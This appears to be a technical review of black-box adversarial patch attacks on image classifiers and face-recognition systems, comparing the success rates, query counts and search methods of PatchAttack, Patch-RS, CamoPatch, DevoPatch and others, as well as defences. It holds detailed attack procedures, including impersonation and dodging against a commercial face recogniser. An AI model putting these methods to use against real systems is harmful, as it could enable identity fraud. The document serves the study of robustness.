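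Coloured rectangles reduced the defended network's accuracy from 61.6% to zero while covering an average of just 0.48% of the image, about 240 pixels or a 15×16 block. Fooling the undefended ResNet-50 took eleven times that area. The defence was trained against faint changes across the whole image, so its failure against extreme changes in one spot isn't surprising. But this doesn't explain why the defended network was so much easier to fool with a plain patch than the undefended one. Its predictions may have been less confident to begin with, as its lower clean accuracy suggests, so that a smaller disturbance could change them.

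The untargeted results with textured patches hide this weakness. They left the network with 1.6% or 1.3% accuracy and covered 4.71% or 2.91% of the image, only slightly less than on ResNet-50. Their fixed size sets a floor, because even a single 2% patch covers four times the area that the coloured rectangles needed. (The paper labels the smaller patches in this test "10%". That must be a slip for 2%, since one 10% patch would already exceed the mean area.)

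Targeted attacks were somewhat harder on this network than on ResNet-50. With 4% patches, they succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% on ResNet-50, and took 13,932 queries instead of 8,643. With 2% patches, the success rate was 84.0%, compared with 97.6%. The defended network was therefore weaker than ResNet-50 against plain patches but slightly stronger against targeted attacks with textured patches, and a single robustness score would not show both differences.

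Local Gradients Smoothing was designed to resist patches that a white-box attacker trains by gradients. Such patches tend to be noisy, so the defence detects regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply and tones them down before the image reaches the classifier. On ResNet-50, it lowered the success rate of PatchAttack's targeted attack with 4% patches from 99.7% to 97.5%, and the mean area the patches covered rose from 9.97% to 13.25% of the image.

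This is the fairest of the three tests, and the defence clearly failed it, although the attacker had to cover a third more of the image. PatchAttack's textures imitate natural surfaces, so they may contain less of the noise that the defence looks for. The agent also queries the defended classifier directly and can learn which textures evade it. Yang and colleagues don't report the query count or the clean accuracy with the defence in place, so it is unclear how much the defence slowed the search or reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs.

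### Was the shape-trained network really shape-biased?

The remaining defence was a network trained to rely less on texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, where they tested classifiers on cue-conflict images. These combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that match either the shape or the texture, the share that match the shape is called the shape bias. It was 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50.

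Geirhos and colleagues then repainted ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. It also coped better with noise, contrast changes and most other distortions. They didn't test the network on patches, but Yang and colleagues proposed it as the best available defence against their attack, reasoning that a network that relies on shape should ignore a patch of lionfish texture.

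The textured patches fooled it almost as easily as they fooled an ordinary network. Untargeted attacks with 4% patches reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, and those with smaller patches reduced it to 0.2%. Targeted attacks with 4% patches succeeded on all 1,000 images, covering 10.31% of the picture and taking 9,229 queries. With 2% patches, the attack needed about 11% more queries than on ResNet-50 and covered slightly more area, which is at most a small sign of resistance.

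However, Geirhos and colleagues had trained three networks on repainted images, and Yang and colleagues probably didn't attack the one with the strong shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper measured all three alongside an ordinary ResNet-50 in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024). The last column gives accuracy under a weak PGD attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.5/255.

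| ResNet-50 training images | Clean accuracy | Shape bias | Accuracy under weak PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 0.21 | 18.4% |
| Repainted only | 60.2% | 0.81 | 12.3% |
| Ordinary and repainted | 74.6% | 0.33 | 22.5% |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 0.20 | 21.2% |

PatchAttack gives the shape-trained network's clean accuracy as 73.70% in a table and 77.70% in the text. Both figures are too high for the network trained only on repainted images. The table's figure fits the last row best. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 72.8% on Yang and colleagues' photographs and 76.1% on the full validation set, so their sample seems to be about 3.3 points harder. If they used the same photographs for both networks, the network in the last row would score about 73.4% on them, which is close to 73.70%.

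If that is right, the supposed shape-based defence had a shape bias of 0.20, the same as an ordinary network's, so it would be no surprise that the attack made "basically no difference" between them. Even if the experiment used the network in the third row, that network still preferred texture two times out of three. The experiment shows that adding repainted images to the training set doesn't stop PatchAttack, but it gives very little evidence about whether recognising objects by shape would.

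The Feature Denoising network may be a better test of that question, although it wasn't designed as one. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that adversarial training switched networks from preferring texture to preferring shape. Gavrikov and Keuper measured shape biases of up to 0.72 in adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. If the Feature Denoising network shares this preference, textured patches can fool a shape-biased classifier, but producing a chosen label is harder. Adversarial training changes a lot besides shape bias, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

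Results from other kinds of attack give little reason to expect shape bias to help. In Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements, the network with the strongest shape bias had the lowest accuracy under PGD. Its clean accuracy was also low, but it kept only 20% of that accuracy under attack, while the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 24%. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a survey of single patterns that fool a classifier on many images, reports that shape-trained networks were as vulnerable to these patterns as texture-trained ones.

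Even the original benefit against noise and blur may have little to do with shape. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on 20 ImageNet classes. An ordinary network classified 63 of 400 cue-conflict images by shape. Pre-training on repainted photographs raised this to 144, and pre-training on drawings of the objects' edges raised it to 155, but only the repainted photographs considerably improved resistance to corruptions. They concluded that the variety of styles in the training data had helped, and that the shape bias was a by-product.

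### What counts as texture

More recent work questions the cue-conflict test. Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. In an example from *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A rising shape bias can mean that a network has become worse at textures without getting better at shapes. That might be enough to make it resist textured patches, but the ratio can't show whether the network got worse at textures or better at shapes.

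Kim and colleagues also found that the textures in these pictures carry information about shape. Across many networks, the classes that were easy to recognise from texture tended to be easy to recognise from outlines too, which shouldn't happen if the textures contained no information about shape. People's agreement about what they saw was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with cleaner pictures, on which agreement rose to 0.80 for textures and 0.98 for shapes.

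This matters for PatchAttack because the cue-conflict images and its texture dictionary both come from matching Gram matrices. The jump in targeted success from 26% to nearly 100% shows that classifiers respond strongly to class-specific patterns inside a small patch, but not whether they are responding to the lionfish's surface texture or to a recognisable piece of fin. One way to test this would be to cut the successful patches into small tiles and shuffle them.

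Burgert and colleagues' criticism of the cue-conflict test gives another reason its scores may be a poor guide to patches. The misleading texture fills the whole picture, including the background, so a network that adds up local evidence across the image receives much more evidence for the texture class. A patch covering 3% of the image supplies evidence from only one spot, though the agent chooses that spot.

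### Vision transformers and CutMix

All of PatchAttack's original victim models were convolutional. A vision transformer instead splits the image into tiles and represents each one using information from all the others. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) ran the untargeted textured attack on DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, and on a ResNet-50 of similar size and accuracy. They allowed up to four patches, covering at most 10% of the image in total.

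DeiT-S, a transformer, kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, but some of this gap may come from differences in training. DeiT-S was trained with three kinds of data augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images, that ResNet-50's training did not include. One of them, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another and adjusts the label to reflect both, which is very similar to training against patches.

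Bai and colleagues therefore retrained ResNet-50 with the same augmentations.

| Network and augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under textured patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50, RandAug (random image edits) | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50, MixUp (blends whole images) | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix and RandAug | 76.7% | 52.4% |
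| DeiT-S, all three | 76.8% | 47.7% |

With CutMix alone, the convolutional network slightly outperformed the transformer without losing clean accuracy. Transformers' apparent advantage against this attack therefore came largely from their training. When the attack could use ten patches, accuracy fell to 34.5% for the best ResNet-50 and 28.9% for DeiT-S, so CutMix made the attack harder but did not stop it.

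The plain ResNet-50's 19.7% accuracy under attack is also far above the 0.3% in Yang and colleagues' test. Bai and colleagues don't state their query limit, and they capped the total patch area at 10% of the image, while the original attack could cover up to 16%. Accuracy under the same attack on the same architecture can therefore vary widely with the threat model and setup.

Burgert and colleagues found that training had a similar effect when they tested networks on images with shuffled pieces. With a modern training recipe, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy, up from 28% and close to a standard vision transformer's 64%. People kept 76%. Perhaps small patches fooled the older networks easily because those networks relied too heavily on small pieces of objects, whether or not those pieces count as texture. Nobody in these studies ran both tests on the same networks, so the connection is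 a guess. It would explain why CutMix, which regularly replaces part of the object, did so much more against the attack than repainting did.

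## Random search on the same task

PatchAttack combines a learned search with a library of ready-made textures, and readers can't tell from its success rates alone how much each contributes. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues tried to separate the two by letting Fawzi and Frossard's sampler choose from the same colours and textures as PatchAttack's agents. Both methods attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 images, with the usual limits of 10,000 and 50,000 queries.

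| Patches and goal | Search | Goal reached | Mean area covered | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured rectangles, untargeted | sampler | 99.8% | 16.88% | 10,000 |
| | agent | 100% | 5.41% | 9,681 |
| Coloured rectangles, targeted | sampler | 24.8% | 69.63% | 50,000 |
| | agent | 25.9% | 18.45% | 28,361 |
| Up to four 4% textures, untargeted | sampler | 98.9% | 5.42% | 3,522.5 |
| | agents | 99.7% | 5.06% | 1,137 |
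| Up to ten 4% textures, targeted | sampler | 99.8% | 10.89% | 14,345 |
| | agents | 99.7% | 9.97% | 8,643 |

Textures raised the sampler's success rate in targeted attacks from 24.8% to 99.8%, one image in 1,000 more than the agents. Yang and colleagues credited their texture dictionary for the two methods' similar success rates and areas. With plain rectangles, however, the trained agent covered only about a third of the sampler's area in untargeted attacks and about a quarter in targeted ones.

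The remaining advantage of learning is that the agents used fewer queries, 68% fewer in the untargeted test and 40% fewer in the targeted one. Much of this difference may come from a stopping rule, because the sampler probably spent a fixed number of queries on every patch, even if an early draw had already fooled the classifier. In the untargeted test, its mean of 3,522.5 queries over 1,000 images gives a total of exactly 1,409 × 2,500, and 2,500 is the query limit divided by the maximum of four patches. The targeted total is exactly 2,869 × 5,000, and 5,000 is the limit divided by the maximum of ten patches. These totals imply averages of 1.4 and 2.9 patches per image, which fit the areas in the table.

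The agents could stop early, and used roughly 900 queries per patch in the untargeted test and 3,500 in the targeted one. If the sampler had also stopped at its first success, the gap would have been smaller by an unknown amount. The agents did cover 7% to 8% less area, so their placements were probably a little better.

### How Patch-RS works

Both searches in that test took their patterns from a library. Croce and colleagues instead used a search that generates the patch's pattern itself. Their Sparse-RS is a random-search framework for attacks that change only a few pixels, and Patch-RS is its version for patches. Like any random search, Patch-RS keeps a change only if it helps, in this case by lowering a loss.

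For untargeted attacks, the loss is the margin between the true class y and its strongest rival:

L = f_y − max f_r, over all classes r other than y

Here f is a class's score before softmax. The difference between two such scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so an attacker who sees only probabilities can still compute it. For the goldfinch photograph, with 0.90 for "goldfinch" and 0.04 for "bee eater", the loss is ln(0.90/0.04) = 3.11. The loss turns negative exactly when the label changes, unlike PatchAttack's untargeted reward. For targeted attacks, the loss is −ln y′, where y′ is the target class's probability. This is TPA's targeted reward with the sign reversed, so the two targeted attacks optimise the same quantity.

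The untargeted search runs as follows.

1. Drop 1,000 squares of random size and colour onto a black patch. Red, green and blue are each either off or at full strength, which allows eight colours. Paste the patch onto the image and compute the loss.
2. Propose one change. Four times out of five, repaint a random square inside the patch in one of the eight colours. The fifth time, leave the pattern alone and shift the whole patch by a random distance.
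3. Query the victim model. Keep the change if the loss has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Return to step 2 until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

Targeted attacks shift the patch only once in ten steps, because they use larger patches and have more pixels to paint.

Both kinds of change get smaller over time. In a 224×224 image, a shift can be up to 168 pixels in each direction at the start, and this maximum falls steadily to zero. In a 20×20 patch with a limit of 10,000 queries, the repainted squares are about 13 pixels wide at first, 6 pixels after 50 queries and 2 pixels after 1,000. From about query 4,000 the search repaints single pixels, and later it changes only one colour channel of a pixel.

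Suppose the goldfinch photograph with its patch has a loss of 3.11. Repainting a square changes the two probabilities to 0.80 and 0.08, which lowers the loss to 2.30, so the search keeps the new square. The next proposal shifts the patch, which changes the probabilities to 0.85 and 0.05 and raises the loss to 2.83, so the search moves the patch back.

Croce and colleagues also varied how often the search moves the patch instead of repainting it. Patch-RS fooled ResNet-50 on 79.5% of images with the standard ratio of one shift to four repaintings, 79.6% with equal numbers of each, and 72.0% with nine shifts for every repainting. Moving the patch too often therefore lowers the success rate somewhat, but the exact ratio isn't critical.

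### One small patch against VGG and ResNet

Croce and colleagues compared Patch-RS with TPA on 500 ImageNet images, allowing one patch per image. They also included an attack that paints the patch by following gradients and shifts it a few pixels at a time. They ran it once with true gradients, which need white-box access, and once with gradients estimated from queries.

| Attack | VGG-16 success | Mean / median queries | ResNet-50 success | Mean / median queries |
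|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Untargeted, 20×20 patch, limit 10,000** | | | | |
| TPA | 46.1% | 6,085 / 8,080 | 49.0% | 5,722 / 5,280 |
| Estimated gradients | 55.1% | 5,879 / 7,230 | 40.6% | 6,870 / 10,000 |
| Patch-RS | 87.8% | 2,160 / 429 | 79.5% | 2,808 / 438 |
| True gradients | 98.3% | – | 82.2% | – |
| **Targeted, 40×40 patch, limit 50,000** | | | | |
| TPA | 5.1% | 29,934 / 34,000 | 6.0% | 31,690 / 34,667 |
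| Estimated gradients | 23.9% | 44,134 / 50,000 | 18.4% | 45,370 / 50,000 |
| Patch-RS | 72.7% | 22,912 / 14,407 | 55.6% | 30,290 / 34,775 |
| True gradients | 99.4% | – | 94.8% | – |

Patch-RS succeeded far more often than TPA. In the untargeted test on ResNet-50, its success rate came within three percentage points of the white-box attack's. The query counts include failed images, and TPA can stop before reaching the query limit, so its counts make it look more efficient than it is. In the targeted test on ResNet-50, the two median query counts are almost equal, but Patch-RS had succeeded on half the images by about query 34,775, while TPA had mostly stopped without success.

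The estimated-gradient attack, which isn't a random search, also beat TPA in both targeted tests. This suggests that being able to choose pixels freely mattered more than the search method. Croce and colleagues also tried painting the patch with two existing norm-bounded methods, Square Attack and SignHunter, and both were within ten points of Patch-RS. The choice of painting rule made much less difference than being able to paint the patch.

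The comparison was fair to TPA. For untargeted attacks, Croce and colleagues got the best settings directly from PatchAttack's developers: 25 policy updates with 400 draws each. For targeted attacks, they adapted the published code and used 50 updates with 1,000 draws each. The agent therefore changes its policy only 25 or 50 times, while random search can accept or reject a change after every query. Updating so rarely is a weakness of TPA at this budget.

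The size limit is a bigger problem. A 20×20 patch covers 0.8% of the image and a 40×40 patch covers 3.2%. Both are less than half of what TPA covered on average in its original tests, where it could also add more patches. A 20×20 piece of a texture also fits very little of the target class's pattern. The comparison fairly tests which attack works better with one small patch, but it doesn't show that random search is better than reinforcement learning in general, because the two attacks also choose from different patterns.

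### Later attacks without gradients

Later attacks also generate their own patterns and beat TPA by similar margins. *CamoPatch*, by Williams and Li, builds a 40×40 patch from 100 semi-transparent circles. Seven numbers describe each circle: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. The attack makes small random changes to these numbers and keeps the better version. Once the patch fools the classifier, the search also favours patches that resemble the part of the image they cover.

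CamoPatch chooses the patch's position by simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse position early in the search, much as Metropolis-Hastings sampling does. This made no real difference on ordinary VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks, but it raised the attack's success rate by four percentage points on two adversarially trained ones. Accepting some worse positions may help more when the victim model is harder to fool.

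With 10,000 queries per image, CamoPatch succeeded on 87% to 97% of images across six classifiers, Patch-RS on 81% to 94%, and TPA on 48% to 67%. Williams and Li attacked only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so these rates are 100% minus the accuracy they report after each attack. TPA's textured patches were about as conspicuous as Patch-RS's coloured squares. On ResNet-50, the L2 distance between the patch and the area beneath it (apparently normalised) was 0.61 for TPA, 0.67 for Patch-RS and 0.08 for CamoPatch.

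Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, searched jointly over the shape, number, position and content of irregular patches. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, used much simpler pieces, thin coloured rectangles (strokes) at any angle. Their attack tries 25 random strokes, adds the best one and repeats. Once the strokes cover enough of the image, it removes one at a time and tries 25 replacements. The next table gives their results on ResNet-50 with about 2% of the image covered and a limit of 10,000 queries.

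| Attack | Untargeted success | Mean queries | Targeted success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 43.0% | 7,544 |
| IMPACT | 96.4% | 1,044 | 57.8% | 7,148 |
| Patch-RS | 93.6% | 1,408 | 20.0% | 8,885 |
| TPA | 57.0% | 5,091 | 15.4% | 9,479 |

Gupta and colleagues ran only STROKE for this comparison and took the other three rows from the IMPACT paper. When they reran IMPACT and Patch-RS, untargeted success was 95.8% and 92.4%, close to the IMPACT paper's figures. They did not rerun TPA.

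STROKE's 2% limit is also looser than a per-image limit, because the attack stops adding strokes only when the average coverage over all images reaches 2%. Images misclassified after only a few strokes lower that average, so harder images can receive more than 2%. This probably improves STROKE's result somewhat, but it can't explain its 41-point lead over TPA.

STROKE also complicates the earlier finding that plain patches rarely produce a chosen label. Its strokes are plain too, but in targeted attacks each covers only about 12 pixels, so covering 2% of an image takes more than 80 strokes. That many separately coloured strokes effectively form a pattern. PatchAttack's coloured rectangles may have failed in targeted attacks because it used only three.

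Results from three of these comparisons show that TPA improves slowly as the area grows. All the results are for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries. The first row comes from Croce and colleagues, the next two from the IMPACT figures, and the last from Williams and Li.

| Area allowed | TPA success | Patch-RS success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 49.0% | 79.5% |
| 1% | 51.0% | 88.2% |
| 2% | 57.0% | 93.6% |
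| 3.2% | 61.0% | 84.1% |

Patch-RS should not get worse with a larger patch, so its drop in the last row must come from differences in setup. Only comparisons within a row are reliable. The targeted results vary even more. TPA reached 15.4% in the IMPACT figures but only 6.0% in Croce and colleagues' test, even though that test allowed a larger area and five times as many queries. Croce and colleagues' adapted settings may therefore have made TPA look weaker at targeted attacks than it is, although Patch-RS was ahead in both tests.

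### When the attacker sees only the label

The order reverses when the victim model returns only its top label. Chen, Li and colleagues tested this case on ResNet-152 in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023). To run attacks that need scores, they turned each label into made-up scores, giving about 0.9 to the predicted class and splitting the rest among the other classes.

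These scores stay the same until the label changes, so Patch-RS can't build on partial progress. TPA's agent can't learn either, because every draw gets the same reward and subtracting the baseline leaves zero. Both attacks can only guess, but TPA guesses with pieces of target-class textures.

| Attack on ResNet-152, labels only | Untargeted success | Mean queries | Targeted success | Mean queries |
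|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPA | 84.8% | 2,768 | 82.0% | 12,614 |
| Patch-RS | 55.4% | 4,754 | 0.1% | 49,950 |
| DevoPatch | 100% | 1,350 | 100% | 1,262 |

The patches covered about 10% of the image in the untargeted test and 24% in the targeted one. TPA's 82.0% in the targeted test is probably the clearest evidence that its textures are strong, since learning can hardly have contributed.

DevoPatch, Chen and colleagues' own attack, gets around the missing scores by starting with a patch that already works and using its area to measure progress. It takes a photograph that the victim model gives the target label and pastes a large rectangle of it over the image at the same position. It then tries to shrink the rectangle without losing the label.

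The attack keeps a group of ten rectangles, each described by four whole numbers. To make a new one, it takes the smallest rectangle, adds the difference between the coordinates of two others, and changes each coordinate by −1, 0 or 1. If the new rectangle still produces the target label and is smaller than the largest in the group, it replaces the largest. This is a form of differential evolution, a standard search method that needs no gradients.

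DevoPatch's 100% success rates are hard to compare with the other methods' rates, because it starts with a successful image and can leave a large patch on a difficult one, whereas TPA and Patch-RS had to work with a fixed area close to DevoPatch's average. DevoPatch's low query count is more impressive. It also needs only one suitable photograph, while TPA needs a whole dictionary. Pictures from the internet worked about as well as ImageNet ones.

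Chen and colleagues also tested face recognition, replacing TPA's textures with the photographs that DevoPatch used. On one standard face dataset, the attacks tried to make the ArcFace network accept two different people as the same person. TPA succeeded on 52.5% of pairs with a mean of 27,353 queries, while DevoPatch succeeded on every pair with a mean of 960. Both attacks used the same photographs but TPA's area was again fixed, so much of the gap probably comes from DevoPatch's use of area to guide its search.

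### When a learned policy saves queries

Giving every choice the same credit works for PatchAttack's five choices per patch, but with the 1,200 colour values of a 20×20 patch, an agent would learn almost nothing about which values had helped. Patch-RS avoids this problem by changing either one small square or the patch's position at each step, so any change in the loss must come from that step.

A learned policy therefore seems most likely to save queries when it chooses among a few ready-made options, the victim model returns scores, and the attacker can cover perhaps 5% to 10% of the image. Even then, the saving over plain sampling may be well below the factor of three in PatchAttack's untargeted test. When the model returned scores and the attacker could cover no more than about 3% of the image, random search with free pixels did better in every comparison. Random search also needs no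 texture dictionary, so it is easier to use against a private classifier.

None of these studies compared Patch-RS with TPA when scores were available and patches covered around 10% of the image, which is where TPA did best in its original tests. They also didn't try starting with a good piece of texture and using random search to repaint it. Such an attack would begin with evidence for the target class and could then adapt each pixel to the image and victim model.

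## Learning the pattern together with the place: faces, traffic signs and video logos

PatchAttack's agents can only use textures from a premade dictionary, which may not contain the best pattern for a given position. Two later attacks let the pattern change during the search. One targets face recognition and uses gradients from surrogate models to generate a new pattern for every position the agent tries. The other targets video classifiers. Its agent picks a logo, a style and a position, and a random search then changes the logo's pixels.

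### Patterns that only work in one place

In *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022) first experimented on 1,000 face photographs. They fixed a patch's position beside an eye, an eyebrow or another feature, then used gradients to find a pattern that made a face-recognition model name the wrong person. The patterns looked like the neighbouring feature with a different shape. A patch near the left eye resembled an eye, though not that person's, and a patch on an eyebrow changed the eyebrow's outline.

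They then tried each finished pattern at every permitted position on the face. The patterns worked mostly near their original positions, and the wrong person's score fell as the patch moved away. Wei and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose the pattern and the position together. If the attacker perfects the pattern first, almost any move weakens the attack, even when another position would have worked better with its own pattern.

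They got this result partly because they fitted each pattern to a single position, whereas Brown and colleagues trained their sticker over many positions. Still, fitting to one position is probably the better choice for a small patch, which doesn't have to work anywhere else.

Wei and colleagues also describe PatchAttack as a two-step method because its textures are finished before the search starts.

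### How six numbers control a whole patch

The patch in the face attack is 25×30 pixels, or 2,250 colour values. With three surrogate models, the agent chooses only six numbers: two coordinates, a weight for each surrogate and a step size. The attacker then generates the patch on their own computer, without querying the victim model.

1. Put the patch at the chosen position and compute each surrogate's loss. For an untargeted attack, the loss is 1 − fᵢ, where fᵢ is the score that surrogate i gives to the true person. For a targeted attack, fᵢ(ŷ) replaces it, where ŷ is the person to be imitated.
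2. Add up the losses using the weights: L = ρ₁ℓ₁ + ρ₂ℓ₂ + ρ₃ℓ₃, where the weights ρ sum to 1.
3. Compute the gradient of L, rescale it, and add it to a running total of earlier gradients. The total keeps the pattern from changing direction at every step.
4. Move every pixel value in the patch up or down by the step size ε, according to the sign of the running total.
5. Repeat from step 1 until the patch has had 150 updates.

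The weights matter because surrogates often disagree about a pixel. The gradients in this example are invented.

| Surrogate | Gradient at one pixel | Share with equal weights | Share with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace34 | +0.2 | +0.067 | +0.12 |
| ArcFace50 | +0.1 | +0.033 | +0.03 |
| FaceNet | −0.5 | −0.167 | −0.05 |
| Sum | | −0.067 | +0.10 |

The pixel gets darker with equal weights and lighter with the second set. Many other pixels also switch direction, so changing three weights can change the whole patch. The search is small because it only considers patterns that work against some mixture of the surrogates. If no mixture resembles the victim model, the agent is unlikely to find a good patch.

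### The agent and its updates

The agent is a U-Net, a network that takes an image and returns maps of the same size. It returns one map per surrogate, and all its choices come from these maps.

- **Position.** A softmax turns each map into probabilities over pixels, and the agent averages them and draws the patch's top left corner. Positions that would cover the eyes, nose or mouth get a probability of zero, because face-recognition systems often include a check that the face is live, and a patch there could interfere with it.
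- **Surrogate weights.** The agent takes the average of each map and applies a softmax to get a typical weight for each surrogate. It then draws the actual weights from narrow bell curves around these values.
- **Step size.** One more layer turns the position probabilities into probabilities for 20 step sizes, from 0.01 to 0.20.

Within a round, the agent draws the weights independently of the position. It therefore can't learn to use different weights on the forehead and the cheek, which PatchAttack's LSTM could in principle do. The pattern still fits its position because the attacker computes new gradients for each position the agent draws.

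The reward is 1 − F(x_adv, y) for an untargeted attack and F(x_adv, ŷ) for a targeted one, where F is the victim model's score, y is the true person and ŷ is the target. In each round, the agent draws five sets of choices, queries the victim model with the five resulting patches, and makes one REINFORCE update from the average. It stops when the attack succeeds or after 50 rounds, so it makes at most 250 queries.

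The published update has no baseline, so with only five samples per round it must be noisy.

### Results on five face recognisers

Wei and colleagues attacked four public face-recognition networks and Tencent's commercial face-recognition service. One member of the group works at Tencent. Each public network identifies a person by comparing the photograph with stored faces of 5,752 people and returning the closest match with a similarity score. To attack one of these networks, the group used the other three as surrogates, and to attack the commercial service they used all four. In face recognition, an untargeted attack is called dodging and a targeted one is called impersonation.

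| Victim model | Dodging success | Mean queries | Impersonation success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 96.65% | 11 | 72.83% | 27 |
| ArcFace34 | 72.86% | 18 | 50.28% | 66 |
| ArcFace50 | 72.09% | 27 | 49.50% | 36 |
| CosFace50 | 62.50% | 23 | 40.08% | 77 |
| Commercial service | 52.19% | 46 | 37.56% | 91 |

These query counts cover only successful attacks. Counting each failure as the full 250 queries would raise the mean for dodging FaceNet from 11 to about 19, and the mean for impersonation on the commercial service from 91 to about 190. Both would still be far fewer queries than PatchAttack or random search typically uses.

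Eleven queries is about two rounds of five, so in the easiest case a typical attack succeeded after the agent had updated its policy only once or twice from a random start. Learning can't have contributed much there, though it may have helped more on the harder victim models.

### The surrogates do most of the work

The choice of surrogates made a large difference. With FaceNet as the only surrogate, dodging succeeded on 10% to 17% of images across the other victim models. ArcFace50 alone reached 61% on ArcFace34 and 33% on CosFace50. The group attributes such differences to how similar the networks are, and FaceNet has a different architecture from the other three. But that can't be the whole explanation, because attacks using any one of those three as the only surrogate succeeded against FaceNet on 85% to 89% of images, so FaceNet seems to be easy to attack as well as a poor surrogate.

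A patch can also transfer without any queries. GenAP, the method from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition*, restricts the pattern to face-like features so that it transfers better to unseen models. In Wei and colleagues' tests, its dodging success rate was 58.5% on FaceNet, 57.0% on ArcFace50 and 56.5% on CosFace50. Their own attack's success rate was 38 points higher on FaceNet but only 6 points higher on CosFace50.

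*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) gives stronger evidence that low query counts don't depend on reinforcement learning. Its attack is norm-bounded and places no patch, so it searches only over the surrogate weights. It starts with equal weights, raises and lowers one weight slightly, queries the victim model with the image from each setting, and keeps the better one. With 20 surrogates, targeted attacks on VGG-19 succeeded on 95.9% of images with a mean of 3.0 queries. In a smaller test, 54% succeeded on the first query, before any search.

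In the same experiments, the attack succeeded less often against a victim unlike the surrogates. Cai and colleagues prepared a sequence of images using VGG-19 as a stand-in and tried them on six other classifiers that returned only labels. Targeted success was close to 100% on five convolutional networks, but only 63% on a large vision transformer. The group says the attack needs diverse surrogates, which are easy to collect for ordinary image classification but may not be for other tasks.

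An attacker can also use surrogate models to choose where to put a patch. In *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023) tried a ready-made pattern at every position on 100 faces. The successful positions formed clusters, and the clusters overlapped considerably between models trained in different ways. An attacker could therefore find the promising regions on a surrogate, then query the target model only with patches in those regions.

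### Comparison with PatchAttack

Wei and colleagues ran PatchAttack on the same task.

| Victim model and goal | PatchAttack success | Mean queries | Joint attack success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, dodging | 94.54% | 1,204 | 96.65% | 11 |
| ArcFace50, dodging | 65.44% | 1,566 | 72.09% | 27 |
| CosFace50, dodging | 61.43% | 1,632 | 62.50% | 23 |
| FaceNet, impersonation | 68.95% | 2,389 | 72.83% | 27 |
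| ArcFace50, impersonation | 44.00% | 3,324 | 49.50% | 36 |
| CosFace50, impersonation | 35.56% | 3,878 | 40.08% | 77 |

The joint attack used 50 to 110 times fewer queries, but its success rate was only one to seven points higher. So the fixed dictionary doesn't seem to have been a severe limit on what PatchAttack could find. (The paper doesn't explain which textures PatchAttack used on faces, so a better dictionary might have narrowed the gap further.)

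Wei and colleagues' attack computed gradients on three trained face recognisers, its surrogates, while PatchAttack had to learn about faces by querying the victim model. Wei and colleagues call the comparison fair because the victim model was never among the surrogates, but it would be fairer to let PatchAttack's agents train on the surrogates first.

The joint attack and PatchAttack both did better than methods that vary only the pattern or only the position. Averaged over the six tests in the table, the joint attack succeeded on 66% of images and PatchAttack on 62%. Moving a ready-made sticker succeeded on 39%, and estimating gradients for a patch in a fixed position succeeded on 47%. Alternating between pattern and position succeeded on 55%.

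The ablation study also suggests that position matters a lot. When the agent chose only the position, with equal surrogate weights and a fixed step size of 0.1, average success was 69.8%. The full attack averages 77% across the three victim models in the dodging table. If the ablation used the same models, also learning the weights and step sizes added about seven points. The group didn't test the most informative alternative, drawing positions and weights at random without learning.

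The patch found with the surrogate models can also serve as a starting point for a slower search. In an attack on FaceNet, Wei and colleagues kept the patch's position fixed and refined its pixels with gradients estimated from queries to the model. Impersonation success rose from 72.83% to 87.37%, but the mean number of queries rose from 27 to 1,311. From a random start, the same refinement reached only 50.52% with 2,874 queries.

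### Defences, printed patches and traffic signs

Local Gradients Smoothing, the defence that PatchAttack also got past, had little effect on the face patches, lowering dodging success on FaceNet only from 96.65% to 95.64%. A defence that blocks out dense clusters of influential pixels did better, cutting success on ArcFace50 from 72.09% to 46.10%. Wei and colleagues still judge that these defences "cannot effectively weaken the attack performance", which seems too harsh for the second defence, since it reduced the success rate by more than a third.

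They attribute the weak results to face recognisers always using many parts of the face, so a patch that alters one feature doesn't dominate as a patch can with an ordinary classifier. This may also help explain where the patches end up. On all three networks examined, the most common place was between the eyebrows, with 43% to 58% of patches. That spot is close to important features, though the patch may not cover them.

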